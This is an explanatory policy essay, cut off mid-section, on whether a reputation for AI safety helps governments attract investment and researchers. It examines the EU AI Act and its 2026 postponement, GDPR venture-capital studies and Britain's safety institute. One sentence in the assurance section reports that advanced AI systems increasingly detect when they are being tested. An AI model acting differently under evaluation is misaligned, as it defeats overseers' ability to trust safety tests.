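# AI safety as an economic opportunity: how governments use it to attract investment and talent

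## The argument that safety brings investment and talent

Governments compete for the AI industry with tax relief, electricity, computing power and visas. Some have added a reputation for AI safety, which means preventing AI systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The argument is that this reputation will attract inward investment (the money, offices and jobs that foreign companies bring into a country) and researchers who might otherwise work elsewhere. Much of the effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that build them. Several governments have also set up safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without powers to regulate.

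*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often governments pair the two aims. Faveri and Bhasin searched worldwide for national AI strategies and coded the 74 they could obtain in English, counting updated strategies separately from the originals. Ethical use of AI is a principle in 68 of the 74, and becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59. They do not report how many strategies contain both, but it must be at least 53, or about 72 per cent, because only 6 lack the principle and 15 lack the goal.

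That is a loose proxy, because ethical use covers privacy and transparency as well as safety, and a government can want to lead in AI without trying to attract foreign firms. The codebook has separate entries for safe and responsible AI, attracting AI businesses, and attracting international talent, but the published results don't show how many strategies combine them. Fewer than 30 strategies focus on legislation and regulation, and only 23 include human rights among their goals. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", which means using ethical language without matching commitments.

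Putting two aims in one document does not explain how one would serve the other. Speeches on the subject tend to run together four explanations:

- People and firms adopt AI more widely when they trust it.
- Companies and researchers settle where the state has safety expertise.
- Safety testing is itself an industry, with services to export.
- Early, clear rules make a country predictable, and other countries copy its standards.

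Each of these claims could be true without the others, and they call for different policies. For example, a safety institute might attract researchers without imposing rules on anyone, but the adoption claim usually leads to rules for those who sell to the public.

### Trust and adoption

An Australian policy institute called regulation "the foundation for trust and adoption", eCommerceNews Australia reported, and Australia's minister has made a similar argument. The argument holds only if people avoid AI because they distrust it, and if they notice the safety measure and find it reassuring. It would count against the argument if AI use rose while confidence fell, or if people who don't use AI mostly gave other reasons.

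In the United States, chatbot use has risen while confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has fallen. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, a much larger share than in the summer of 2024, and the share using ChatGPT had risen from 34 to 44 per cent in a year. Over roughly the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 per cent. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, more than cited privacy or accuracy.

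Distrust does not seem to be the main reason businesses hold back from AI, though unclear regulation is an obstacle for some. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by Britain's technology ministry, surveyed 3,500 firms in early 2025 and found that only 16 per cent used AI. The most common obstacles were seeing no need for it and lacking the skills. In 100 follow-up interviews, most firms said that worries about trust had neither stopped nor delayed them. But of the firms that named unclear regulation as an obstacle, 72 per cent rated it a significant one. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (2026), an analysis of data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, also lists uncertainty about the law among the four reasons firms give most often, along with skills and data protection. Firms that do not know what the law requires want clear rules, but those rules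 could be either lenient or strict.

The better evidence for the adoption claim comes from asking people what would reassure them. In a 2024 survey described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 72 per cent of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Australian patients in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) asked for review by a clinician and for clear responsibility when something goes wrong. However, people who feel more comfortable with AI may still not use it.

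Experiments with labels are less encouraging. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered trial with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a notice that the AI was sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree. The notice lowered their trust in the system and their likelihood of returning to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Warnings naturally put people off, so the trial does not refute the claim, but it shows that honest safety information can reduce adoption. Reassuring labels have had mixed results, and certificates had no effect on trust in some of the experiments reviewed in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025). These doubts apply less to health care and finance, where a hospital or bank may be unable to buy a system without evidence that it is safe.

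### An invented example

Even if the adoption claim is true, it does not follow that any company will move. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 possible customers for an AI product priced at 100. Without a safety rule, 40 per cent of them buy it, and the firm takes in 40,000. A rule that costs the firm 3 per cent of its revenue raises that share to 45 per cent. Revenue rises to 45,000, and the firm keeps 43,650 after paying 1,350 to comply. If serving the extra customers costs almost nothing, as with much software, the firm is about 9 per cent better off, and it would still gain if the rule cost anything less than 11 per cent of revenue.

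A firm based abroad that sells into the same market under the same rule also keeps 43,650. It gains as much as a domestic firm, so it has no new reason to move to the country. The result changes if the rule binds only firms based in the country, and it then depends on what buyers can see.

| Invented case | Firm in the country keeps | Firm abroad keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40,000 | 40,000 |
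| Rule binds every seller | 43,650 | 43,650 |
| Rule binds local firms only; buyers cannot tell the products apart and trust them all more | 43,650 | 45,000 |
| Rule binds local firms only; buyers can tell, and trust only the local product more | 43,650 | 40,000 |

The rule gives firms a reason to leave if buyers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones. If buyers can tell, a foreign firm has something to gain by coming, but it can buy the same certificate without moving if the testers accept customers from abroad. A location advantage then has to come from something else, such as cheaper compliance close to the regulator. If a local firm could comply for 2 per cent of revenue instead of 3, it would keep 450 more, which it could put towards the cost of an office.

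At present, buyers mostly cannot tell how safe an AI product is. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) describe AI as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot distinguish good products from bad and so discount every seller's claims. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent of whom thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The gap between the two figures is wide, though the sample is small and the paper argues for certification as the solution.

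### State expertise and costly signals

The claim about expertise is that a safety institute draws researchers and companies to the country where it is based. Researchers will come only if the institute offers something they cannot get elsewhere, such as access to unreleased models or colleagues worth moving for. Companies need to save time or money by being nearby, which is a harder condition to meet because a developer can give a foreign institute access to a model without opening an office there. The claim would look weak if the institute's recruits already lived in the country, or if the same companies opened similar offices in places with no institute.

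The argument gets little support from what companies ask for. *How governments are driving AI adoption for economic growth*, an article on the OECD's AI website that summarises a Google report, lists infrastructure, a skilled workforce, supportive policy, predictable taxes and reliable, affordable energy as the things that bring investment. The list includes protection against cyberattacks but not a state's ability to test models. Google is an interested party, and the article's passage on foreign investment is mainly about data centres, which drew $144 billion of new-build foreign investment in 2024, about 9 per cent of all foreign direct investment. Data centres need land and power, while research offices depend on the people they can hire, so safety expertise might matter to research offices but not to most of the investment.

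Outsiders also have to believe that the expertise will last. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term costly signals for statements or actions that will cost the sender something if it backs down. The idea is that a commitment persuades only if it would be expensive to fake. CSET distinguishes four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment before an audience that will punish a retreat, as when a government promises to test AI models.
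- *Sunk costs* fall at the start, as with a testing facility or a licensing system.
- *Instalment costs* fall later and keep falling, as with continued verification of AI systems.
- *Reducible costs* fall at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

CSET wrote about rivalry between states, so its scheme applies imperfectly to investment. Under that scheme, a minister's speech is a weak signal unless somebody will hold the minister to it, and a laboratory with its own computers and staff is a stronger one. But a well-funded institute can look like a good employer to a researcher and like the beginnings of a regulator to a developer. CSET also warns that several signals sent together can contradict one another.

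The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers and states will cut more corners on safety if they cannot show one another that their work is unthreatening, because they will fear being outcompeted. A state that could check such claims would have something to offer careful developers, if their rivals and customers accepted its findings.

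### Testing as an export

AI assurance is the services and tools used to measure, test or certify whether an AI system can be trusted. Britain's government has published forecasts that the market for it will grow substantially. The claim that a country can export assurance depends on there being customers who will pay, local firms with some advantage over foreign testers, and foreign buyers or regulators who accept the results. The claim would be weaker if revenue came mainly from the home government, or if AI developers did most of the testing themselves.

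Demand for assurance appears to come largely from law. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, found that citing compliance with existing and expected regulation was a powerful way for staff to get their employers to fund responsible AI work. Customers must follow the law of the markets where they sell, so European rules can create work for testers in London or Singapore, and a country can in principle export assurance while regulating very little at home.

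Economic theory suggests that companies will spend too little on AI safety without rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which a provider supplies an AI model and other firms build products on it. Without regulation, the provider and the firms face a collective-action problem and invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. A moderate legal minimum for the provider helps whenever the firms are also investing something. However, the firms top up the provider's safety work only to the level that suits them, so they spend less when the provider does more. A rule aimed at frontier developers may therefore shrink the assurance industry's market for testing among firms that build on their models.

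An assurance industry could sell flawed safety tests abroad at a profit and prevent little harm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that most tests examine a model before release and outside the setting where people will use it, and that advanced systems increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### Early rules and regulatory competition

Regulatory competition occurs when governments shape their rules in light of what other governments offer. It can lower standards, because firms may move work to wherever the rules are weakest, known as regulatory arbitrage, and governments may loosen their own rules to keep them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes this reasoning, quotes OpenAI's warning that arbitrage would drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight and that even modest requirements could "undermine our national security".

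Competition between governments can also push standards up. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the European Union's export of its rules the "Brussels effect". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a global firm facing many sets of rules complies with the strictest, then lobbies other governments to adopt it, because the firm has already paid to comply and the expense would be an obstacle for its competitors. In October 2024, *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) described fierce competition among states to set the agenda for governing AI.

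Early rules bring investment only if they are clear and stable and the market they govern is too valuable for companies to abandon. A government that rewrites its rules before companies have finished complying loses the predictability that was meant to attract them. The claim would also be weaker if other countries copied the rules and the investment went elsewhere. This is quite possible, because a country can influence other countries' rules without attracting investment, and a standard that every country has adopted no longer distinguishes the country that wrote it. Strict regimes are also not the only predictable ones, since a company can plan just as well around a stable promise not to regulate.

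### The version for poorer countries

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that countries that mostly import AI need safety and security for lasting innovation. ("Global Majority" refers to the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, among others.) Failures hurt poorer states more because they have less capacity to absorb a shock; a ransomware attack in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4 per cent of its annual output. Security also builds trust, they argue, citing M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose institutional backing and robust security reassured users and made wide adoption possible. They add that clear and stable rules encourage foreign investors. They blame neglect of local risks for the failure of the Bataan nuclear plant in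 the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated.

The examples do not support the argument well enough. M-PESA shows that a secure service can spread quickly, but not how much of its growth came from security and how much from the lack of other ways to send money. The essay also puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10 per cent of their output, or $4.12 billion, which is plainly wrong because the continent's output is in the trillions of dollars. Wiaterek and colleagues concede that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, which weakens the claim about adoption. The argument about avoiding losses is stronger because it does not depend on opinion abroad.

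African governments have so far given the argument limited attention. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) rated the AI strategies and policy frameworks of 13 African countries. All 13 scored high on economic development, and 6 scored low on safety. One explanation is that safety is a luxury good, which governments fund after schools, hospitals and power stations. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in this explanation but consider it incomplete. They argue that disinformation and misuse of surveillance already cause harm in Africa, and that large technology firms help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

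### Why the evidence is hard to read

The four claims are hard to test because investment and talent are difficult to attribute to safety policy. Governments count announced investments, but a company may spread a pledge over many years, include projects it had already planned, or drop it. Even when the money arrives, nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. A developer that opens an office in a capital with a safety institute may have come for the universities, the customers or the language.

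Investment statistics are of limited help because a few transactions dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts very large deals at about 73 per cent of the value of global AI investment. In 2025 IT infrastructure took 65 per cent of European AI venture capital, but one investor country accounted for most of that, and within the EU's 27 members the share was 28 per cent. Talent does not reliably follow capital either. The same study found that more venture capital in one year went with more AI hiring in the next, but only after it adjusted for differences between countries and years, and even then the result only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance.

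It is also hard to tell whether safety attracts investment and talent by comparing countries on the strength of their policies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores what eight jurisdictions provide on paper and expressly does not estimate results. It does not combine national figures for AI workers, because sources define the occupations differently. It does report private AI investment in 2024, which was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and took in 24 times as much as Britain, but it also has large capital markets and many leading developers were already there, so it would be a mistake to credit the lack of a law. Similarly, a company that opens an office in a country with a safety institute may have come for other reasons.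 Its own explanation is useful, but a company that has just moved in has a strong incentive to praise its host.

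## The European Union: trustworthy AI as a selling point

Trustworthy AI is the European Union's name for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. The term covers safety, along with privacy, fairness and transparency. Since 2018 European politicians have promoted it both as protection for the public and as something European companies could sell. The EU had less venture capital than the United States and few technology companies as large as the American ones, so a reputation for reliable products was one of the advantages it could try to create by law.

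Germany made the commercial case early, adopting an AI strategy in November 2018 under the slogan "AI made in Germany", which its government hoped buyers worldwide would come to recognise as a mark of quality. The strategy also promised at least 100 new AI professorships. A month later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, described leadership on ethics as a possible competitive advantage for European firms in its coordinated plan with the member states.

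In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper (a document that sets out ideas for later legislation) subtitled "A European approach to excellence and trust". Excellence meant research and investment, and the Commission hoped to attract more than €20 billion a year for AI over the following decade. Trust meant binding rules for high-risk AI and a voluntary quality label for other systems. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026) describes the White Paper as an announcement that the EU intended to be the first economic power to regulate AI comprehensively. At a meeting that October, European leaders invited the Commission both to propose ways of raising public and private investment in AI and to give a clear definition of high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

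The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 to improve trust in AI and encourage its development and use. The Act bans some practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the main duties of a provider are to manage risks, govern its data, document the system, provide for human oversight and keep monitoring the system once it is on the market. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risk. Legislators added those extra duties, the part of the Act closest to frontier AI safety, to the 2021 proposal during negotiations that ended in December 2023.

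The second aim relies on the claim that trust increases adoption. Even if that is true, the Act also covers foreign sellers, so it gives a company in California no particular reason to open an office in Munich.

### The Brussels effect

Supporters also expected the Brussels effect to spread the Act's rules far beyond Europe. Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation*, an essay critical of EU privacy law, traces the idea to a 2012 paper by Bradford and attributes the effect to the size of the EU's market. Kahn (2021) reported in *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation likely to have an impact*, published on the day of the proposal, that the Act could become a de facto standard for much of the world. The Council, which represents the member states, still described the Act as a possible global standard when it gave its final approval in May 2024.

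The effect depends on companies finding it awkward to treat Europe separately, but software developers can often withhold a feature from European users and keep it everywhere else. The EU then loses a product without spreading its rules to other markets. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, mention the complaints that Meta and Apple made about regulation in 2024, when Meta held back its upcoming multimodal models from the EU and Apple held back some of its AI features.

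*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with a less ambitious reading of the Act, "experimentalist governance", in which the EU's approach is one among several and regulators in different countries learn from each other. European firms may profit from having complied first if the world adopts the EU's rules, but no country's firms would keep such a lead for long if countries borrow rules from one another.

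### From trust to investment

By 2024, debate within the EU had shifted to competitiveness. In a report that year, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, argued that regulatory burden was one of the main causes of the EU's economic lag. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, the Commission launched InvestAI to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models.

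The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented it at Stanford University as an effort to attract AI researchers and start-up founders to the EU. Stanford HAI's *Europe's Innovation Pivot* summarises the offer as better infrastructure, streamlined regulation and easier access to capital. Trustworthy AI had set Europe apart in 2018, but the Commission was now competing on much the same terms as everyone else.

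In October 2025, the European Commission announced €1 billion for AI research and adoption. Jones (2025) noted in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that the plan left the AI Act's requirements unchanged. On 19 November, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

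Part of the reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished writing the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, working groups were drafting standards in ten areas, and the draft on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish, and that firms that follow the published standards will be legally presumed to comply.

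The delay still weakened the EU's claim to offer predictable rules. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, calls the postponement understandable but argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them damages the EU's credibility as a rule-setter. It adds that the delay would not give the EU the scale, capital or technological independence it needs. Firms that prepared early for August 2026 have the strongest grounds for complaint, because they paid to comply before their competitors had to.

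### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have taken effect. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the original deadlines.

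| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins, including against makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; labelling of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
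| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, where firms test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

Several changes reduce what companies must do. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms file simplified technical documents. It also moves machinery to a list of products regulated mostly by their own sector's law, so the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission may also limit duties for other products where sector law already gives equal or better protection.

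Moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 also lets another 16 months' worth of products qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its maker later changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Other changes tighten the rules. The two new bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gains sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover. Parliament and the Council also reinstated a requirement that providers register systems they consider exempt from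 the high-risk category.

The postponement thus applied to products such as hiring software and medical devices. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, and frontier developers now face a more powerful regulator. A company choosing where to put a frontier research office gained very little from the delay.

### How researchers try to measure the effect of a law

Two methods appear in most of the research. One is the event study, which measures how a company's share price moved in the days around an announcement and subtracts the movement expected from the market as a whole. If a share that normally tracks the market rises by 3 per cent while the market rises by 1 per cent, the remaining 2 percentage points are the "abnormal return", which researchers treat as investors' judgement of the news. The method works only if the news was a surprise and nothing else affected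 the same companies that week. The AI Act was not a complete surprise in April 2021, because a draft had leaked a week before.

A difference-in-differences comparison takes the change in a group that a law affects and subtracts the change in a group that it does not. In an invented example, the number of new AI companies falls from 100 to 95 in the EU and rises from 100 to 110 in the United States. The EU's change is minus 5 and the American change is plus 10, so the estimated effect of the law is minus 15. Only 5 of those 15 companies are an observed decline. The other 10 are companies the EU would have gained if it had grown as the United States did, so the estimate is right only if the EU would have grown that much without the law.

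Researchers check this assumption by testing whether the two groups moved in parallel before the event. AI data often fail this check. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the event, and three of its four annual comparisons failed. The fourth, of employment growth, passed and showed no effect.

### Privacy law and American investors

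The most detailed evidence on foreign investment concerns privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data and carries large fines. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a study of 97,717 investment deals in 24 EU countries and the United States between 2014 and 2019.

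After May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13 per cent. The researchers estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. They found no statistically significant fall in deals by EU investors, so the loss was in foreign investment, which governments hope to attract with a reputation for good regulation.

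The details suggest that American investors found European companies harder to judge under the new law. Companies that depended on data and those raising money for the first time lost the most. The average distance between a European company and its lead investor's headquarters shrank by 14 per cent. The share of European deals with both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points, mostly because Americans joined without leading, so that a local partner could deal with the regulation. A revised version of the study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), followed established investors over time and found that Americans led fewer investor groups and made fewer investments alone. Who leads can matter to a start-up as much as the money, because lead investors do most of the work of assessing a company.

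The 21 per cent figure may overstate what Europe lost. The comparison is with American deals, so a deal that moved from Berlin to Boston counts twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The pullback also weakened over time as investors adapted. Two of the researchers acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

An earlier journal article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that most of the damage came after enforcement began in 2018, and considerably less between the law's adoption and then. If AI rules work the same way, a study of the AI Act's effects before companies have to comply will find little, even if the eventual effects are large.

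The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, on which many companies depend, while the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly require a company to test and document a product. *AI and Productivity in Europe*, an IMF working paper (Misch, Park and Pizzinelli, 2025), treats privacy rules, AI safety rules and rules about who may practise certain occupations as separate limits on how much Europe will gain from AI. It projects that the three together could reduce the gains substantially, but this projection does not measure the effects that safety rules have already had.

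The same caution applies to Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which its data-protection authority imposed on 31 March 2023. Research by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni, summarised in Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used matched European firms as a comparison and found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the ban. Investors evidently disliked the sudden loss of a useful tool, but a duty to test a product before selling it, with years of notice, is a much milder intervention.

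### Share prices after the AI Act's announcement

One result does favour the idea that strict rules can reward companies for being in Europe. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (Chen, Wang and Zhou, 2026), another IMF working paper, uses an event study around the April 2021 proposal. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff had higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with experience of complying with regulation. Size, exposure to foreign markets and lobbying did not explain the effect.

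They explain this by "jurisdictional capital", a company's knowledge of the EU's regulatory environment, which lets it handle a new law more cheaply than a company without that knowledge. They also found that companies with this knowledge later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less of a presence there. This is the closest the research comes to showing a location advantage that results from regulation.

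The advantage is mainly for companies already established in the EU. The effect was stronger where a firm's presence there was stable and concentrated, which a newcomer cannot achieve quickly. The result also does not show that the proposal was good for share prices in general. It is a comparison between companies, so it would be the same if all share prices had fallen but those of well-established firms had fallen least.

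American companies that came under another European law fared worse. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* examines the EU's directive on sustainability reporting, which reaches some American firms through their European subsidiaries. The shares of those firms fell at key steps towards the directive's adoption, because investors saw greater risk and demanded a higher return. The directive requires disclosure and does not concern AI, but it is a reminder that regulatory experience does not always outweigh the cost of the regulation.

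### Start-ups and medical devices

A thesis completed in Milan in December 2025 tested whether the AI Act discouraged new companies. It compared AI start-up formation before and after April 2021, using data from the business database Crunchbase on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. Formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States, and the result held when checked against the rest of the world and the effects of the GDPR, which were slight and temporary. The thesis attributes the decline to uncertainty about the rules and the expected cost of complying.

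The timing makes that hard to accept fully. ChatGPT's release and the rush of American start-ups that followed both came after April 2021, and this comparison can't distinguish faster growth in America from a decline in Europe. A check against the rest of the world helps, but no other region has as many frontier developers whose models start-ups can build on, or as much venture capital to fund those start-ups. Databases such as Crunchbase also tend to record young companies late, so the last years of the sample are the least reliable.

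Medical AI did not show the same pattern. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of regulatory approvals for AI-enabled devices, new patent filings and venture capital for health-care companies. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act was announced. Average values in the OECD data did differ between EU and non-EU countries, but this comparison was descriptive and did not test the law's effect.

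Health care may be an easy case for the Act. Makers of medical devices already had to prove that their products were safe, so the Act's safety duties changed less for them than for a company that writes hiring software. The Act's effect on health care is also hard to isolate. The EU's new regulation on medical devices began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so a comparison of the years before and after cannot easily separate the effects of the two. AI in medical devices now has until August 2028 to meet the high-risk duties, so most of the costs that might drive companies away are still to come.

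### The research gap between Europe and the United States

In a London School of Economics paper, Tomić and Dragičević tested the broader belief that EU regulation stifles innovation. They compared research and development spending as a share of national income in 33 countries between 2005 and 2023, using 627 observations. They then estimated how far six differences between the EU and the United States could explain the gap in their spending.

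| Difference | Share of the gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51 per cent |
| Mix of industries | 48 per cent |
| Public spending on research | 34 per cent |
| Depth of venture capital | 12 per cent |
| Market integration | 8 per cent |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7 per cent |

The shares add up to about 155 per cent because the factors overlap, so the figure for regulation, often rounded to 2 per cent, is not a portion of a single total. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from minus 4.0 to plus 9.7, which is consistent with no effect and rules out a dominant effect, at least on the outcome measured.

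The figure rests on the OECD's index of product-market regulation, which scores general barriers to competition rather than AI regulation. The data also end in 2023, the year before the AI Act entered into force. The finding is therefore evidence against the claim that regulation in general explains why Europe spends less on research, but it can't show that the AI Act has no such effect. It is more helpful as a guide to what else matters to investors, and other research also points to factors besides regulation. Rishabh and Shreeti, in a paper on AI firms for the Bank for International Settlements, found that these firms invest mostly in their home economies and that venture capital flows to places that already have many of them, though the capital may also be why the firms are there.

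Tomić and Dragičević used patent applications to assess the effect of the AI Act itself. In 2021 the EU's applications in core AI were 98 per cent above their average for 2016 to 2020, compared with 79 per cent for the United States. They count this as a European success, although the rest of the world did better than both, at 102 per cent. A single year is also weak evidence, and most applications filed in 2021 must have come from research that began before the Commission proposed the Act.

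A second test compared the EU with a weighted blend of other countries that had followed a similar path before 2021. The EU's share of AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher. But the same test gave results of that size for countries that had passed no such law, so the difference could easily be chance.

AI patents in the EU followed the running total of its AI policy documents, 17 in all, more closely than they followed the date of the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević infer that firms responded to a growing commitment over several years, which would support the idea that early signals attract innovation. But a running total can only go up, and AI patents were rising almost everywhere, so the two would have risen together even if the documents had no effect on firms.

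The EU paired the AI Act with the €43 billion Chips Act and about €15 billion for digital research. Regulation and subsidy rose so closely together that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects, and they attribute the result to the two combined. The GDPR came with no such money, so its effects are easier to isolate. After it was introduced, patents in privacy technology grew by 23 per cent in the EU and 47 per cent in the United States.

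When they counted only patents they considered high-quality, the order reversed, to 71 per cent in the EU and 44 per cent in the United States. This measure of quality is questionable, because a patent qualifies if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three. A joint application by a French and a German company therefore qualifies automatically, while one by two American companies needs inventors from at least three countries.

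Tomić and Dragičević's evidence on talent has a similar problem. Between 2018 and 2022, European organisations applied for more AI patents with inventors in the United States than American organisations did with inventors in the EU. They take this as evidence against a brain drain. However, the records show where an inventor lived at the time, so a French researcher who had already moved to California counts as American. The data therefore don't capture the people Europe is worried about losing. Europe's surplus also fell from about 47 patents in 2018 to 22 in 2022.

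### Why the results differ

Some of these findings can be reconciled. If a law is expensive for newcomers to understand, established companies will gain an advantage and fewer people will start new ones. The rise in share prices reported by the IMF and the fall in start-ups reported in the Milan thesis could then be effects of the same law. These effects might not show up in research spending or patents, because large companies account for much of both. This outcome might satisfy a government that wants jobs from established multinationals, but it would not satisfy one that hopes to grow its own frontier developers.

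The studies also examine laws at different stages. The GDPR research covers a law that companies had to obey, and it found larger effects after enforcement began. All of the AI Act research measures responses to a proposal that did not yet cover general-purpose models. It is relevant to safety rules only because it reflects investors' and founders' guesses about what such rules would cost. Nobody can measure the actual cost of complying with the high-risk duties until 2028 at the earliest, because the duties have been postponed and no company has had to comply yet.

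There is no comparable study of the duties for frontier models, which have applied since August 2025. Only a few companies are subject to the strictest duties, and they choose office sites one at a time. The methods above need many similar companies, so evidence about frontier developers will probably have to come from individual decisions.

### What companies report

Business surveys offer firmer conclusions, but the organisations behind them often want a particular answer. Jones reported on a survey about the effects of AI regulation, published in October 2025 by the App Association, a trade group for small technology companies. Nearly 60 per cent of the small European firms surveyed said that regulation had delayed their products. A third had removed or downgraded features to comply, largely with requirements on data handling and safety checks, while 60 per cent had made no such changes.

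The association used the results to argue for a pause in Europe's rules, a pause Draghi had also called for the month before. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the association's funding came from Apple, which has disputes with EU regulators. This is a reason to look closely at what the answers include, though it does not make them false.

In the same survey, 44 per cent of small American firms also reported delays, although the United States has no comparable federal law. The difference is about 16 percentage points, and even that cannot come from complying with the AI Act's high-risk duties, which did not apply at the time. The delays must have come from privacy law, other rules or preparing for duties that the EU has since postponed. The complaint about unclear rules has better support, since it also appears in the Eurostat data described earlier. The postponement has prolonged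 the uncertainty.

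## Britain's AI safety institute and the researchers it recruited

Britain offered companies and researchers a government that understood frontier AI, and it left binding rules for later. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the offer at London Tech Week on 12 June 2023. His *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) opened with the wish to keep Britain among the world's technology capitals and later proposed the country as "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". A Reuters report carried by ThePrint described the speech as a pitch for London to industry leaders. The UK government's press release from the same day, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), described investment in technology businesses as a key driver of growth. Sunak told the audience that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", according to City AM's *AI doesn’t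 respect national borders so Britain must lead on global safety*.

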